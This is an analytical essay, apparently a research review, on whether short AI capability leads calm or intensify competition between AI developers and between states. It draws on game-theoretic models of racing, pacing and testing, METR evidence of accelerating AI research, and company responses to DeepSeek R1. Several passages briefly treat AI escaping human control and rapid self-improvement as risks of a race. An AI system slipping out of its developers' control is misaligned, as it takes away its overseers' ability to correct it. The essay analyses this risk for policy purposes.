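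But both countries accelerating also remains an equilibrium, however small the first-mover advantage. Once one country accelerates, both face the added risk of disaster, so going slowly doesn't protect the other and only reduces its chance of being first. In the two-developer example, by contrast, a developer that waited was safer than one that rushed. A smaller first-mover advantage is thus more reassuring about accidents that mainly hurt the company responsible than about disasters that hurt everyone. For such disasters, Abraham and colleagues think countries would need ways to verify each other's restraint.

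Their formula also covers a case they leave out, in which the second country does better than the first. If B is larger than A, perhaps because copying is so cheap, holding back is best whatever the other country does. Fast following would have to be very effective to produce that result, since it would have to make leading worse than following, not just shrink the leader's advantage.

### No finish line

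Arbel and Tokson think the American government has misjudged what it can gain from a lead in AI. The White House's AI Action Plan compares the competition with China to the space race, but AI has no event like the Moon landing that would clearly end the race. A country could make its lead permanent only by using it to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it into submission. Arbel and Tokson argue that anyone who wants to do this should say so openly, and that it might not work. Many of China's nuclear systems aren't connected to networks, so even very advanced AI might not be able to disable them.

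Arbel and Tokson also argue that a breakthrough can shift the competition in the follower's favour. Before OpenAI released o1, the American lead depended largely on chips, data and money. o1 showed that reasoning models worked, which moved the competition towards algorithms, where Chinese companies could innovate with less hardware. Arbel and Tokson still think an American lead is worth having, but only in the way a lead in any other industry is. They expect that without talk of a race, companies would take more time to test their systems, if only to avoid being sued.

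Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, applies similar reasoning to governments that drop safety rules to go faster. Abiri argues that dropping the rules makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, the rules would have caused long delays, and the security gained by leading outweighs the new dangers. Abiri calls the first condition the durable lead assumption and offers more evidence against it than against the other two. In Chatbot Arena, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Over roughly the same period, the gap on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3. The gap narrowed even though America had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and received nearly twelve times as much private investment.

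These figures make followers look unusually close to the leaders. They come from early 2025, when open-weight models came closest to the leaders on the ECI, and MMLU was an old test that no longer separated the best models well. Later measurements still show a lag of months, however, which is short enough to support most of Abiri's argument.

A short lead may still be valuable, as Abiri concedes. If a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, such as breakthroughs in defence, giving up safety rules to gain that lead might be rational.

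Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, gives a practical reason to doubt that a lead of a few months would be enough. The American military can take over a year to certify a new model for its most sensitive work. Graylin cites reports that the military used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 20 months old, to plan recent operations against Iran. At that pace, a four-month lead would be over before the military could use the model. A government that believed it was about to win or lose everything would presumably speed up certification, but it would then be using a poorly tested model in a war.

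### If nobody can dominate

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) at first assume, as supporters of a race do, that AGI is possible soon, that it would give its owner a decisive advantage, and that rivals may also be racing. They then ask whether racing would be in a country's own interest, and revise a table of payoffs as their argument proceeds. The first three versions are below, and only the order of the numbers matters.

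| | Both hold back | You race alone | You hold back alone | Both race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is another prisoner's dilemma. In the second row, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race, because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including AI that escapes human control, misuse by whoever controls it, and a war started to stop a rival from getting it first. Solving the technical problem of making AI do what its developers intend would address only the first.

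Racing also leaves less time to solve that problem. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Tests that show a model is dangerous also help little if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

Only the third row depends on how long leads last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think progress may be more gradual than supporters of racing often imagine, with no threshold beyond which AI defeats anyone without it. A country whose AI has reached level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Winning would then require a large lead, which a close follower would prevent. They therefore lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

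That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. In the third row, racing and holding back are equally good if the rival holds back, and racing is better if the rival races. Racing is therefore never worse, so a country unsure what its rival will do would still race.

However, the table keeps the payoff for holding back alone at 0 in all three rows, even though fast following mainly improves the position of the country that comes second. If a leader probably can't dominate, the country that holds back alone is in less danger, so its payoff should be higher. They say in a footnote that losing would be much less frightening without a decisive advantage, because the loser could catch up. Raising the payoff would help their case. If it were 2, holding back would be better against a rival that races and just as good against one that doesn't.

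### Letting the rival take the first risk

A weak first-mover advantage can also make firms wait for each other. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can release a new AI technology in the first of two periods or hold it back for testing. They describe the situation with these quantities:

- λ is the chance that a firm's technology is unsafe. An unsafe technology causes a disaster in the period when the firm releases it.
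- L is what the disaster costs a firm that has the market to itself, in units where a safe technology would earn that firm 1 per period. The firm then withdraws the technology.
- β is the chance that testing detects an unsafe technology. Testing never condemns a safe one.
- ρ measures how strongly the two firms' risks are correlated. At 1, either both technologies are safe or both are unsafe.
- k is the share of the market that a successful first mover keeps after the other firm arrives. It lies between one half and 1, so k − ½ is the first-mover advantage.
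- δ is the weight of second-period profits relative to first-period profits.

Firms that release in the same period share profits and losses equally. Choi and colleagues concentrate on technologies that would lose money on average if a firm released them once without testing. That is the case when

E = (1 − λ) − λL

is negative. If a disaster costs as much as a period's profit, the chance of a flaw must be above 50%. If it costs 19 times as much, a chance above 5% is enough.

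With perfect testing, the firms would earn most in total if both waited. But a firm that goes first can expect to gain

G = δ × (the chance that both technologies are safe) × (k − ½)

Both firms rush if G is larger than the expected loss |E|, and both wait if G is smaller than half of |E|. Between those values, both rushing and both waiting are equilibria, because each firm wants to release early only if the other does, partly because they would share the loss. Choi and colleagues attribute early release in this range to the fear of missing out. As the first-mover advantage shrinks towards zero, so does G, and the firms end up waiting.

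When testing is imperfect, a firm can learn something from its rival's release that its own tests might miss. This matters most when the two technologies are likely to share flaws. The table applies the paper's formulas to three invented cases in which the risks are perfectly correlated, both periods count equally, and a safe technology's profit and a disaster's cost are both 100.

| Case | Rival releases: release | Rival releases: wait | Rival waits: release | Rival waits: wait |
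| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% risk, tests catch 95% of flaws, first mover keeps 90% of the market | **17.5** | 4.5 | **30.5** | 19.8 |
| The same, but first mover keeps 55% | 17.5 | **20.3** | 14.8 | **19.8** |
| 60% risk, tests catch 75%, first mover keeps 55% | 10.0 | **18.0** | 2.0 | **6.9** |

In the first case, both firms release early and earn 17.5 each, though each would have earned 19.8 if both had waited. In the second, the first-mover advantage is much smaller and both wait. These two cases reproduce the earlier two-developer example, with the tests and the learning included explicitly.

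In the third case, both firms wait and earn 6.9, although they would earn 10 each if both released. An early release would reveal whether the technology is safe, which their tests are too poor to show. But a firm that lets its rival release first can enter afterwards without risk and still take 45% of the market. The delay might still be good for everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that if a disaster would do enough harm to society, and the second period doesn't count for much more than the first, it is best that neither firm releases early.

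A weaker first-mover advantage doesn't always change what firms do. Choi and colleagues find that, with costs and profits equal, it can shift firms from releasing too early to waiting too long only if the risk is between one half and two thirds. If the risk is above about 73%, neither firm releases early, however large the advantage.

In the model, fast following makes k smaller, which encourages waiting. But a follower that trains on the leader's outputs may copy some of its flaws, which makes ρ larger. A larger ρ encourages rushing when testing is good, because a firm whose own technology is safe can expect its rival's to be safe too, and so expects competition later. When testing is poor, a larger ρ encourages waiting for the rival to go first. Nobody seems to have measured how far distillation passes on dangerous flaws, so it is hard to say whether the effect of k or ρ would be larger.

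Each firm in this model makes a single release, which it can withdraw. Real AI companies face a release decision with every new model, and the argument for continual racing depends on that repetition.

### Could a few months become a decisive advantage?

The main objection to all these arguments is that they treat the first-mover advantage as fixed, whereas AI that speeds up AI research could make it grow.

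Whether a lead is large depends on how much progress fits into it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by how long a task takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that this length now doubles about every 3.6 months. A lag can therefore be converted into a ratio of task lengths:

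ratio = 2^(lag in months / 3.6)

A leader four months ahead can do tasks about 2.2 times as long as its follower can, and a leader nine months ahead can do tasks about 5.7 times as long. The best public models can do tasks of up to 27 hours, so a follower four months behind would manage about 12.5 hours and one nine months behind about 5 hours. Either follower might still be a useful competitor, and neither looks defenceless.

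If progress speeds up, a lag of the same length leaves the follower further behind. Suppose a leader four months ahead builds a model that doubles the speed of its research. In the four months before the follower reaches that level, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in eight. The follower then gets the same speed-up and covers that distance in four months, so it is still four months behind, but those months now represent twice as much progress.

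| Time for task length to double | One-month lag | Four-month lag | Nine-month lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6 months (late 2026) | 1.2 times | 2.2 times | 5.7 times |
| 1.8 months | 1.5 times | 4.7 times | 32 times |
| 0.9 months | 2.2 times | 22 times | 1,024 times |

This is a problem for Arbel and Tokson, who argue that competitors would soon catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. Competitors would reach a level the leader had already passed, and as long as progress kept accelerating, the leader's capability lead would keep growing. The gap would close only when the leader's progress slowed. A measured lag of four months therefore can't by itself rule out a decisive advantage.

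The ratios shouldn't be taken too literally. A model that can do tasks twice as long isn't twice as powerful, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work. Models have also improved less at research that depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. A leader whose models write excellent code but choose poor research directions would speed up less than the time horizons suggest.

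However, there is now direct evidence of some speed-up. METR examined Anthropic's research in October 2026 and found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025 (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

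Outsiders can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Anthropic evidently thinks secrecy can still protect part of its lead.

### What might stop a leader from pulling away

Theft would limit a lead most directly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI companies generally reach only level two or three on a five-level security scale, whose top level would stop a priority operation by a well-equipped state. A state that stole the leader's weights would have the same model at once. Unlike distillation, this would work even if the leader had never released the model. But a thief needs enough chips to run the stolen model and enough skill to improve it. Theft is also a much more realistic option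 for a government than for Google or OpenAI, so the possibility of theft gives one American company little reason to worry less about another's lead.

Arbel and Tokson's second reply is that research gets harder as it advances. METR's finding makes this less convincing than it was when they wrote in May 2026, at least for the near future. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the finding as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Progress will keep accelerating only if better models add enough research labour, that labour leads to more useful research, and that research improves the models enough to repeat the cycle.

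Limited hardware could break the second of those links. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so having many AI assistants is of limited use if they are all waiting for the same data centre. Davidson thinks the twofold speed-up rules out the claim that a shortage of computing power would prevent any large gain, but that it could still stop the acceleration later. He calls an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself to far beyond human ability, "far from inevitable".

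A hardware limit would slow the leader, but it wouldn't necessarily help the follower. American companies have far more chips than Chinese ones, so they can run more experiments if progress comes to depend on them. Arbel and Tokson expect electricity and industrial capacity to matter too, and China may have the advantage there. No leading American company has nearly as large a hardware advantage over the others as America has over China, so a hardware limit should keep those companies closer together.

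The leader might also lose control of what it had built. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a decisive advantage requires somebody to remain in charge of the AI, and that very rapid self-improvement makes this less likely. In the two-developer example, this would raise the accident risk of rushing well above 10%. If the risk were 50%, rushing would no longer be worthwhile against a rival that waits, even with the large first-mover advantage, because it would yield half of 100, compared with 57 for waiting. But if the rival rushed, rushing would still be better, yielding 30 compared with 19 for waiting.

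Finally, a rival that expected to lose everything could attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think states might sabotage or bomb a leader's data centres if the leader seemed close to a decisive advantage. An attack might well stop the leader, but that possibility offers little reassurance about a race, because the follower would be attacking out of fear, as in Schelling's model, and both countries could have nuclear weapons.

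### What developers believe about the lead

Developers act on the advantage they expect, so they may rush for a lead that turns out to be worth little. If both developers in the first example believe the payoffs are 100 and 20 when they are really 62 and 58, both will rush and each will give up 3 for nothing.

Even a small chance of a lasting lead can be enough to make a developer rush. Suppose a developer thinks the payoffs are probably 62 and 58, but might be 100 and 20 because AI could start to improve itself rapidly. A 4% chance of the larger gap makes rushing the better choice whatever the rival does. If rushing carried a 20% risk of an accident instead of 10%, that chance would have to be about 25%. So evidence that past leads were short can persuade a developer to wait only if it also makes a lasting lead seem very unlikely, or if the developer takes the danger of rushing seriously.

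Many powerful people think a lasting lead is possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a commission that advised Congress in 2024 to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to get AGI first. Graylin notes that the loudest supporters of this view are AI companies and their investors, who would benefit from lighter regulation and more public money.

A false belief can also become self-fulfilling if one country's haste convinces the other that restraint is hopeless. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that no real race to AGI was under way yet, because governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved freely between companies and countries, and many of the best models were open-weight. They concluded that if one country holds back, its rival becomes considerably less likely to race.

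The harm one mistaken rival does depends on who suffers from an accident. In the two-developer example with the small advantage, a well-informed developer should wait even if its rival rushes, since waiting yields 55.1 and rushing yields 54. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, it should rush too, because it will share the harm from any disaster anyway.

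## Do short leads instead produce a race without an end?

If a lead brings in extra profit every month but soon disappears, a developer has to keep moving at full speed to hold its place. On this view, fast following makes the competition endless because no company gets far enough ahead to slow down. A company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less careful rivals, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and it faces that risk again with the next model.

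But repetition alone doesn't make racing worthwhile. In the earlier two-developer example with the small advantage, waiting was the better choice whatever the rival did, and that would still be true over a hundred identical rounds. The argument for continual racing holds only if a delay in one round carries over into the next. Suppose two equally advanced developers each release a model every four months, and one takes an extra month to finish its tests. If it then works at the same speed as before, every later model also arrives a month late. If each month behind costs $50 million (an invented figure), the developer loses $150 million a year for as long as the competition lasts, instead of $50 million once.

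### Two firms that can speed up or slow down

Fudenberg and Koh build a competition of this kind in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Two firms each choose a speed between 0, a complete pause, and 1, which is racing. They can change speed at any moment, and development itself costs nothing. A firm's capability, A, grows at the speed it chooses. Until a disaster happens, firm i earns profit at a rate that depends on its own capability and on that of its rival, firm j:

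profit = exp(αA_i − βA_j)

Here α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together. If α is 1 and β is 0.8, a firm that leads by 0.1 earns about 20% more than its rival.

A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. Only while the more capable firm is above the threshold can a disaster happen, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, λ, is the chance of a disaster per unit of time above the threshold. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g, which carries no risk.

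Only the more capable firm's position affects the hazard. If two firms are level and one pauses while the other races, the racing firm sets the hazard for both, so the pause makes nobody safer. If the pause lasts a tenth of a time unit and both firms race afterwards, the firm that paused earns 9.5% less from then on, with α at 1.

This is why the firms can race forever without either one leading. They start level and move at the same top speed, so neither earns a premium for being ahead. Each keeps going because it would fall behind if it alone stopped.

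### When racing, pacing or both are equilibria

With a constant hazard above the threshold, and strategies that depend only on the current capabilities and the current threshold, Fudenberg and Koh find three cases:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

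The two cutoffs come from two ways of counting the benefit of speed. Moving from pacing to racing adds 1 − g to a firm's speed. If both firms do it, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's progress offsets part of the gain. A firm that treats its rival's speed as fixed counts the full gain of (1 − g)α. Between the cutoffs, racing is too dangerous for the two firms together but still worthwhile for each firm if its rival won't slow down.

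Take a discount rate r of 0.5, with α = 1, β = 0.8 and g = 0.5. The cutoffs are then 0.1 and 0.5. For two firms that start level and on the threshold, the value of each joint path, as a multiple of the starting rate of profit, is

both race: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

both pace: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

| Hazard | Both race | Both pace | Equilibria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 2.86 | 2.5 | Racing only |
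| 0.15 | 2.22 | 2.5 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.4 | 1.43 | 2.5 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.6 | 1.11 | 2.5 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.05, both firms race because racing is worth more to them. If a unit of time is a year, they accept a 39% chance of disaster within ten years. They count only their own lost profits, so the public could want them to slow down long before they want to themselves.

At 0.15 both firms would prefer to pace, but they may race anyway. Two industry leaders described their own position in roughly these terms in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it.

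Comparing the value of joint racing with that of joint pacing shows whether permanent pacing can last. A firm that races alone faces the same hazard as in a joint race, and its rival is no further ahead, so it gets at least the value of joint racing. When that value is 2.86 and joint pacing is worth 2.5, no firm will keep pacing forever. But the comparison can't show whether racing is an equilibrium, because that depends on what a single firm would do against a rival that never slows. At a hazard of 0.4, for example, joint pacing is worth 75% more than joint racing, but racing is still an equilibrium.

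The three cases also leave out strategies that depend on what happened earlier, such as promises and punishments. Fudenberg and Koh prove that racing is the only possible outcome with such strategies if r + λ exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β). The threshold is 8.2 in this example, but r + λ is only 0.55 at the lowest hazard in the table, so their proof doesn't rule out other outcomes there. At a hazard of 0.15, they show that both firms can earn more than they would by pacing if they take turns at risky development, each trusting the other to give way later.

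Restraint also has to start early. At a hazard of 0.15, if the firms are level and already more than about 0.26 above the threshold, both would do better to race on, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean too much lost growth and continued danger. They would get that far above the threshold after about half a time unit of racing.

Faster safety research helps by reducing what a firm gives up when it paces. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.04 and 0.2, and pacing would become an equilibrium even at a hazard of 0.05, though racing would remain one too.

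### How soon a rival can see and answer

So far we have assumed that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop a model in secret and reveal it only when they release it, after a fixed delay. During the delay, a firm can break an understanding to pace without its rival knowing. By the time the rival finds out and starts racing, the first firm has a lead equal to the delay multiplied by 1 − g. Both then move at top speed, so the first firm keeps its lead.

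At a hazard of 0.15, the numbers in the example give these values for a firm that secretly starts racing:

| Delay before the rival sees and responds | Value of breaking restraint | Value of continuing to pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.31 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.49 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.66 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3.09 | 2.5 |

Restraint can hold only if the delay is at most about 0.31 time units, or a little under four months if a unit is a year. A more dangerous technology makes cheating less attractive, and at a hazard of 0.3 restraint can survive a delay of up to 1.4 units. With these thresholds, months of secrecy can prevent restraint even between firms that would hold back if they could see each other's work. The thresholds depend on invented inputs, so they can't be used to judge whether the six weeks for which Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before its announcement was too long.

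Quick matching could therefore support restraint. A company that expects its rivals to notice and respond within weeks has little to gain by breaking an understanding with them. If the rivals can also copy its new AI model, even that small gain soon disappears. The theoretical model leaves out this second benefit because it has no diffusion. In it, a firm can't distil a rival's AI model or hire its staff, and a follower catches up only if the leader slows down.

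That omission also affects the racing result. The model shows that racing can go on forever without a finish line, but it doesn't show that short leads are the cause, because leads in the model don't vanish by themselves. If a company that paused could recover its position by copying, the 9.5% loss would be temporary and the company would lose less by pausing.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay by having outside evaluators follow a company's internal research, as METR has begun to do. This would work only if rivals learned enough from the evaluators to respond, which is doubtful if companies redact as much as Anthropic did from METR's October report.

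*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. In one version of the model, the risk comes from developing the technology, so it ends when both firms have stopped. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where the risk outweighs the extra profit from going further. If they find out too slowly, they may never stop, in which case disaster is certain. But faster detection can also backfire when firms distrust each other.

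Suppose each also suspects the other of being a type that never stops. If each learns a little sooner that the other has stopped, each loses less by waiting for the other to stop first, and an equilibrium in which both stop immediately can break down. That equilibrium returns once detection is fast enough. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm when the two sides distrust each other, although a large one would help.

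### Why level companies try hardest

In older economic models of research races, companies make the greatest effort when they are close together. An early exception is *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), in which two players compete for one indivisible prize and the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. A follower might give up so easily because, as Fudenberg and colleagues had explained, it drops out if it can't jump ahead, even when its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

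Uncertainty about research can keep the follower in the race. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers found that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap between them shrinks. In *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987), Grossman and Shapiro also found that both firms in a two-stage race increase their efforts if the follower draws level. In a laboratory experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025), Kassab and Xie likewise found that randomly paired volunteers in simulated patent races made the most effort, on average, when they were tied.

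Those patent races end when somebody wins. AI competition looks more like the industries described in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000), where a company that has fallen behind must match the leader before it can fight for the lead. Companies that are level innovate to escape a rival that is holding down their profits. Economists call this the escape-competition effect, and *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) also describes it as strongest when companies are neck and neck.

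Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader earns 10 a month and a follower 1, while two companies that are level earn 4 each. A level company gains 6 a month by pulling ahead, and a follower gains 3 by drawing level. If a price war cuts the profits of level companies to 2 each, pulling ahead is worth 8 and drawing level only 1. Falling token prices can therefore give companies at the front more reason to compete and those behind less reason to catch up. Distillation offsets the second effect by making it cheaper to catch up. With both, companies would often draw level and then have a strong incentive to pull ahead again, so they would race continually.

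But the gain from breaking away lasts only until somebody catches up. In the price war, a lead of four months is worth 32, but a lead of one day is worth only about 0.27, so nobody would pay much for it. The escape effect requires leads short enough that companies keep catching up, but long enough for the leader to earn something first. The lags of weeks or months between the leading American companies could easily fall in that range.

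### When a small gap makes a race dangerous

More effort isn't necessarily more dangerous, since a company could respond to a close rival by hiring more researchers and still test its models just as carefully. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes instead that safety slows a team down, which makes the gap between the teams decisive.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner avoids a disaster, it gets a payoff of 1, and each losing team gets 1 minus its enmity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it minds losing. A disaster gives every team 0.

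If everyone knows everyone's capability, the best team chooses

safety = gap to the second team / enmity

up to the maximum of 1. Suppose the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, so the formula gives a safety level of 0.4. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the second team could win by setting its own safety just below 0.4, for an expected payoff of nearly 0.4. Losing would bring it only half of 0.6, or 0.3, so it would cut its safety and overtake. When the leader chooses 0.4, the second team would have to go below 0.2 to win, and it can expect 0.2 by losing. It has no reason to overtake, and the leader wins with a 60% chance of disaster. Halving the gap to 0.1 raises that chance to 80%.

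Fast following would shrink the gap between the leader and its rivals, which makes the race more dangerous. But it could also reduce enmity, because coming second matters less if the loser soon has the same technology. If the gap and enmity both halve, safety doesn't change. If enmity falls to 0.1 while the gap stays at 0.1, the leader can choose full safety. In their case for calm, Arbel and Tokson in effect argue that enmity should be low. But Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will transform the world, which is a reason to expect high enmity.

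Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax the assumption that the best score always wins. In their model, two states compete for a military technology, and a state that is ahead by d, after subtracting safety from capability, wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−md))

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.1, the chance of winning is 52% if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and over 99% if m is 50. When m is close to zero, luck decides the race and both states choose full safety. Disaster usually becomes more likely as m rises, because giving up a little safety then gives a state a much better chance of winning.

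Decisiveness also determines whether it is good for rivals to know how close they are. A state that learns it is far ahead or far behind can relax, but one that learns its rival is level will cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only in very decisive races. In the case they plot, this happens when m is above about 6.

This result differs from the finding that secrecy undermines restraint because these states choose their safety level once and can't react to each other afterwards. They can use information only to judge whether cutting corners would change the outcome. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep adjusting their speed, so they can use information to respond to a breach, and the prospect of a response discourages one. An AI company can react to a rival's release with its next model, which makes Fudenberg and Koh's model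 more realistic for ordinary product competition. The model with a single choice fits better if companies think that one particular AI model could decide the whole race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with two Cold War races. The space race is their example of a race produced by a small, publicly known gap. The Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first satellite, into orbit in October 1957, and the United States, which had let its own programme drift, launched a satellite four months later. They also describe a missile race driven by secrecy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about missile production that same October, and American officials believed they were far behind. By the time they learned otherwise, in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

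Both examples are consistent with the model, but they are weak evidence for it. They involve the same two countries in the same month, and the United States responded by racing in both. Emery-Xu and colleagues have to treat one gap as small and public and the other as large and private.

A close race can also be the safer one. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, lets states wait until they understand a technology before using it. If the states are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind avoids the risky technology unless it catches up, so a close race is dangerous, as in the other models. If they are very hostile and the state that is behind is fairly capable, it risks using an unsafe version because it can't win otherwise. Catching up then reduces the risk. By this reasoning, a crackdown that pushed capable Chinese companies a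 little further behind might make them less careful, especially if their government saw American success as a disaster.

### More companies near the front

Fast following affects how many companies are competing as well as the size of the gaps between them. A company that couldn't afford to discover a new method can keep competing if it can copy one.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more teams usually mean more danger, because the two best are likely to be closer together. With the highest enmity, publicly known capabilities and equal ranges for capability and safety, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take most of the risks. Adding teams can then reduce the danger if capability matters enough, because a weak team is less likely to win.

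Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. In their model, firms divide scarce resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, the industry puts more of it into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that stays out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it might as well try to win.

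In the same model, if one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, the others slow down too. This works best for a company whose promises others can check, and it is one reason a developer might sincerely ask for regulation while spending billions on its next model.

But an earlier paper by one of the three economists, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), found that extra competitors make everyone less reckless. It models players who compete through an activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and the most reckless player determines which activity levels can be an equilibrium. The results may differ because the later model divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms, so adding a firm also changes how much each can devote to safety. It is therefore hard to predict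 from theory how one more follower would affect AI companies, though the usual guess is that it adds pressure.

### A single prize or a stream of profits

Most of these warnings assume a single prize, unlike the argument that short leads calm rivalry. Armstrong and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues all model a contest with one winner. In their models, a tiny edge can decide who wins, so companies that are nearly level have the most to gain from cutting corners. Arbel and Tokson deny that AI offers such a prize. If they are right, these models don't describe competition in AI. But if a few months' lead could become a decisive advantage, the models apply fully, and fast following up to that point would only have kept more competitors close to winning.

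*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how much of the hurry comes from the prize. It models three companies taking AI from automating the engineering of AI models to surpassing human scientists in every field. In a scenario where full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, the companies take 18 months when they compete. A common rule chosen for their joint benefit would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

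A company in Gan's model has two reasons to go faster than the common rule. It bears only part of the danger it creates, and it wants to beat the others to a commercial prize. Removing the contest for the prize first closes over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk, but averaging over both orders of removal lowers the figure to 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, that average is 44%.

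These percentages are partly a product of Gan's method. Gan assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into research, finds that a preference for earlier profits and the shared danger together explain only a small part of this haste, and then sets the strength of the contest for the prize to account for the rest. If real companies race for some other reason, such as overconfidence about safety, the method would still attribute their haste to the prize.

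Fudenberg and Koh's model challenges Arbel and Tokson more directly because it also assumes a race with no finish line, in which firms compete for a stream of profits that none can win outright. The range of hazards in which both firms would rather pace but may race anyway has a width of (1 − g)β, where β is the damage a rival's progress does to a firm. If customers stay with a firm when a rival overtakes it, as some of Anthropic's did, β is small and that range is narrow. The firms might still race at low hazards, but they would do so because growth is profitable for both.

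Instant copying would weaken the incentive in both kinds of model. Gan finds that if every company published its discoveries at once, nobody could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In Fudenberg and Koh's profit formula, if a rival instantly matched a firm's advances, the firm's profit would grow by α − β per unit of progress instead of α, or 0.2 instead of 1 in the example. With no copying, the full incentive returns. Real lags of weeks or months fall between these extremes. A lead lasts long enough to earn money, and a company that pauses can recover some, but perhaps not all, of what it loses.

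## How have AI companies responded when rivals caught up?

In public, leading AI companies have mostly responded to close rivals by promising to go faster. OpenAI and Anthropic have also rewritten their safety policies so that some precautions depend on what competitors do. Companies seem to be racing continually rather than relaxing because a lead is worth little. But judging by release dates, they have sped up less than you might expect, and the same companies have kept many safeguards and held back some of their strongest models.

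### The weeks after R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, on the day Nvidia's shares fell sharply, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that R1 was impressive for its price and that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor". He promised much better models and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*.

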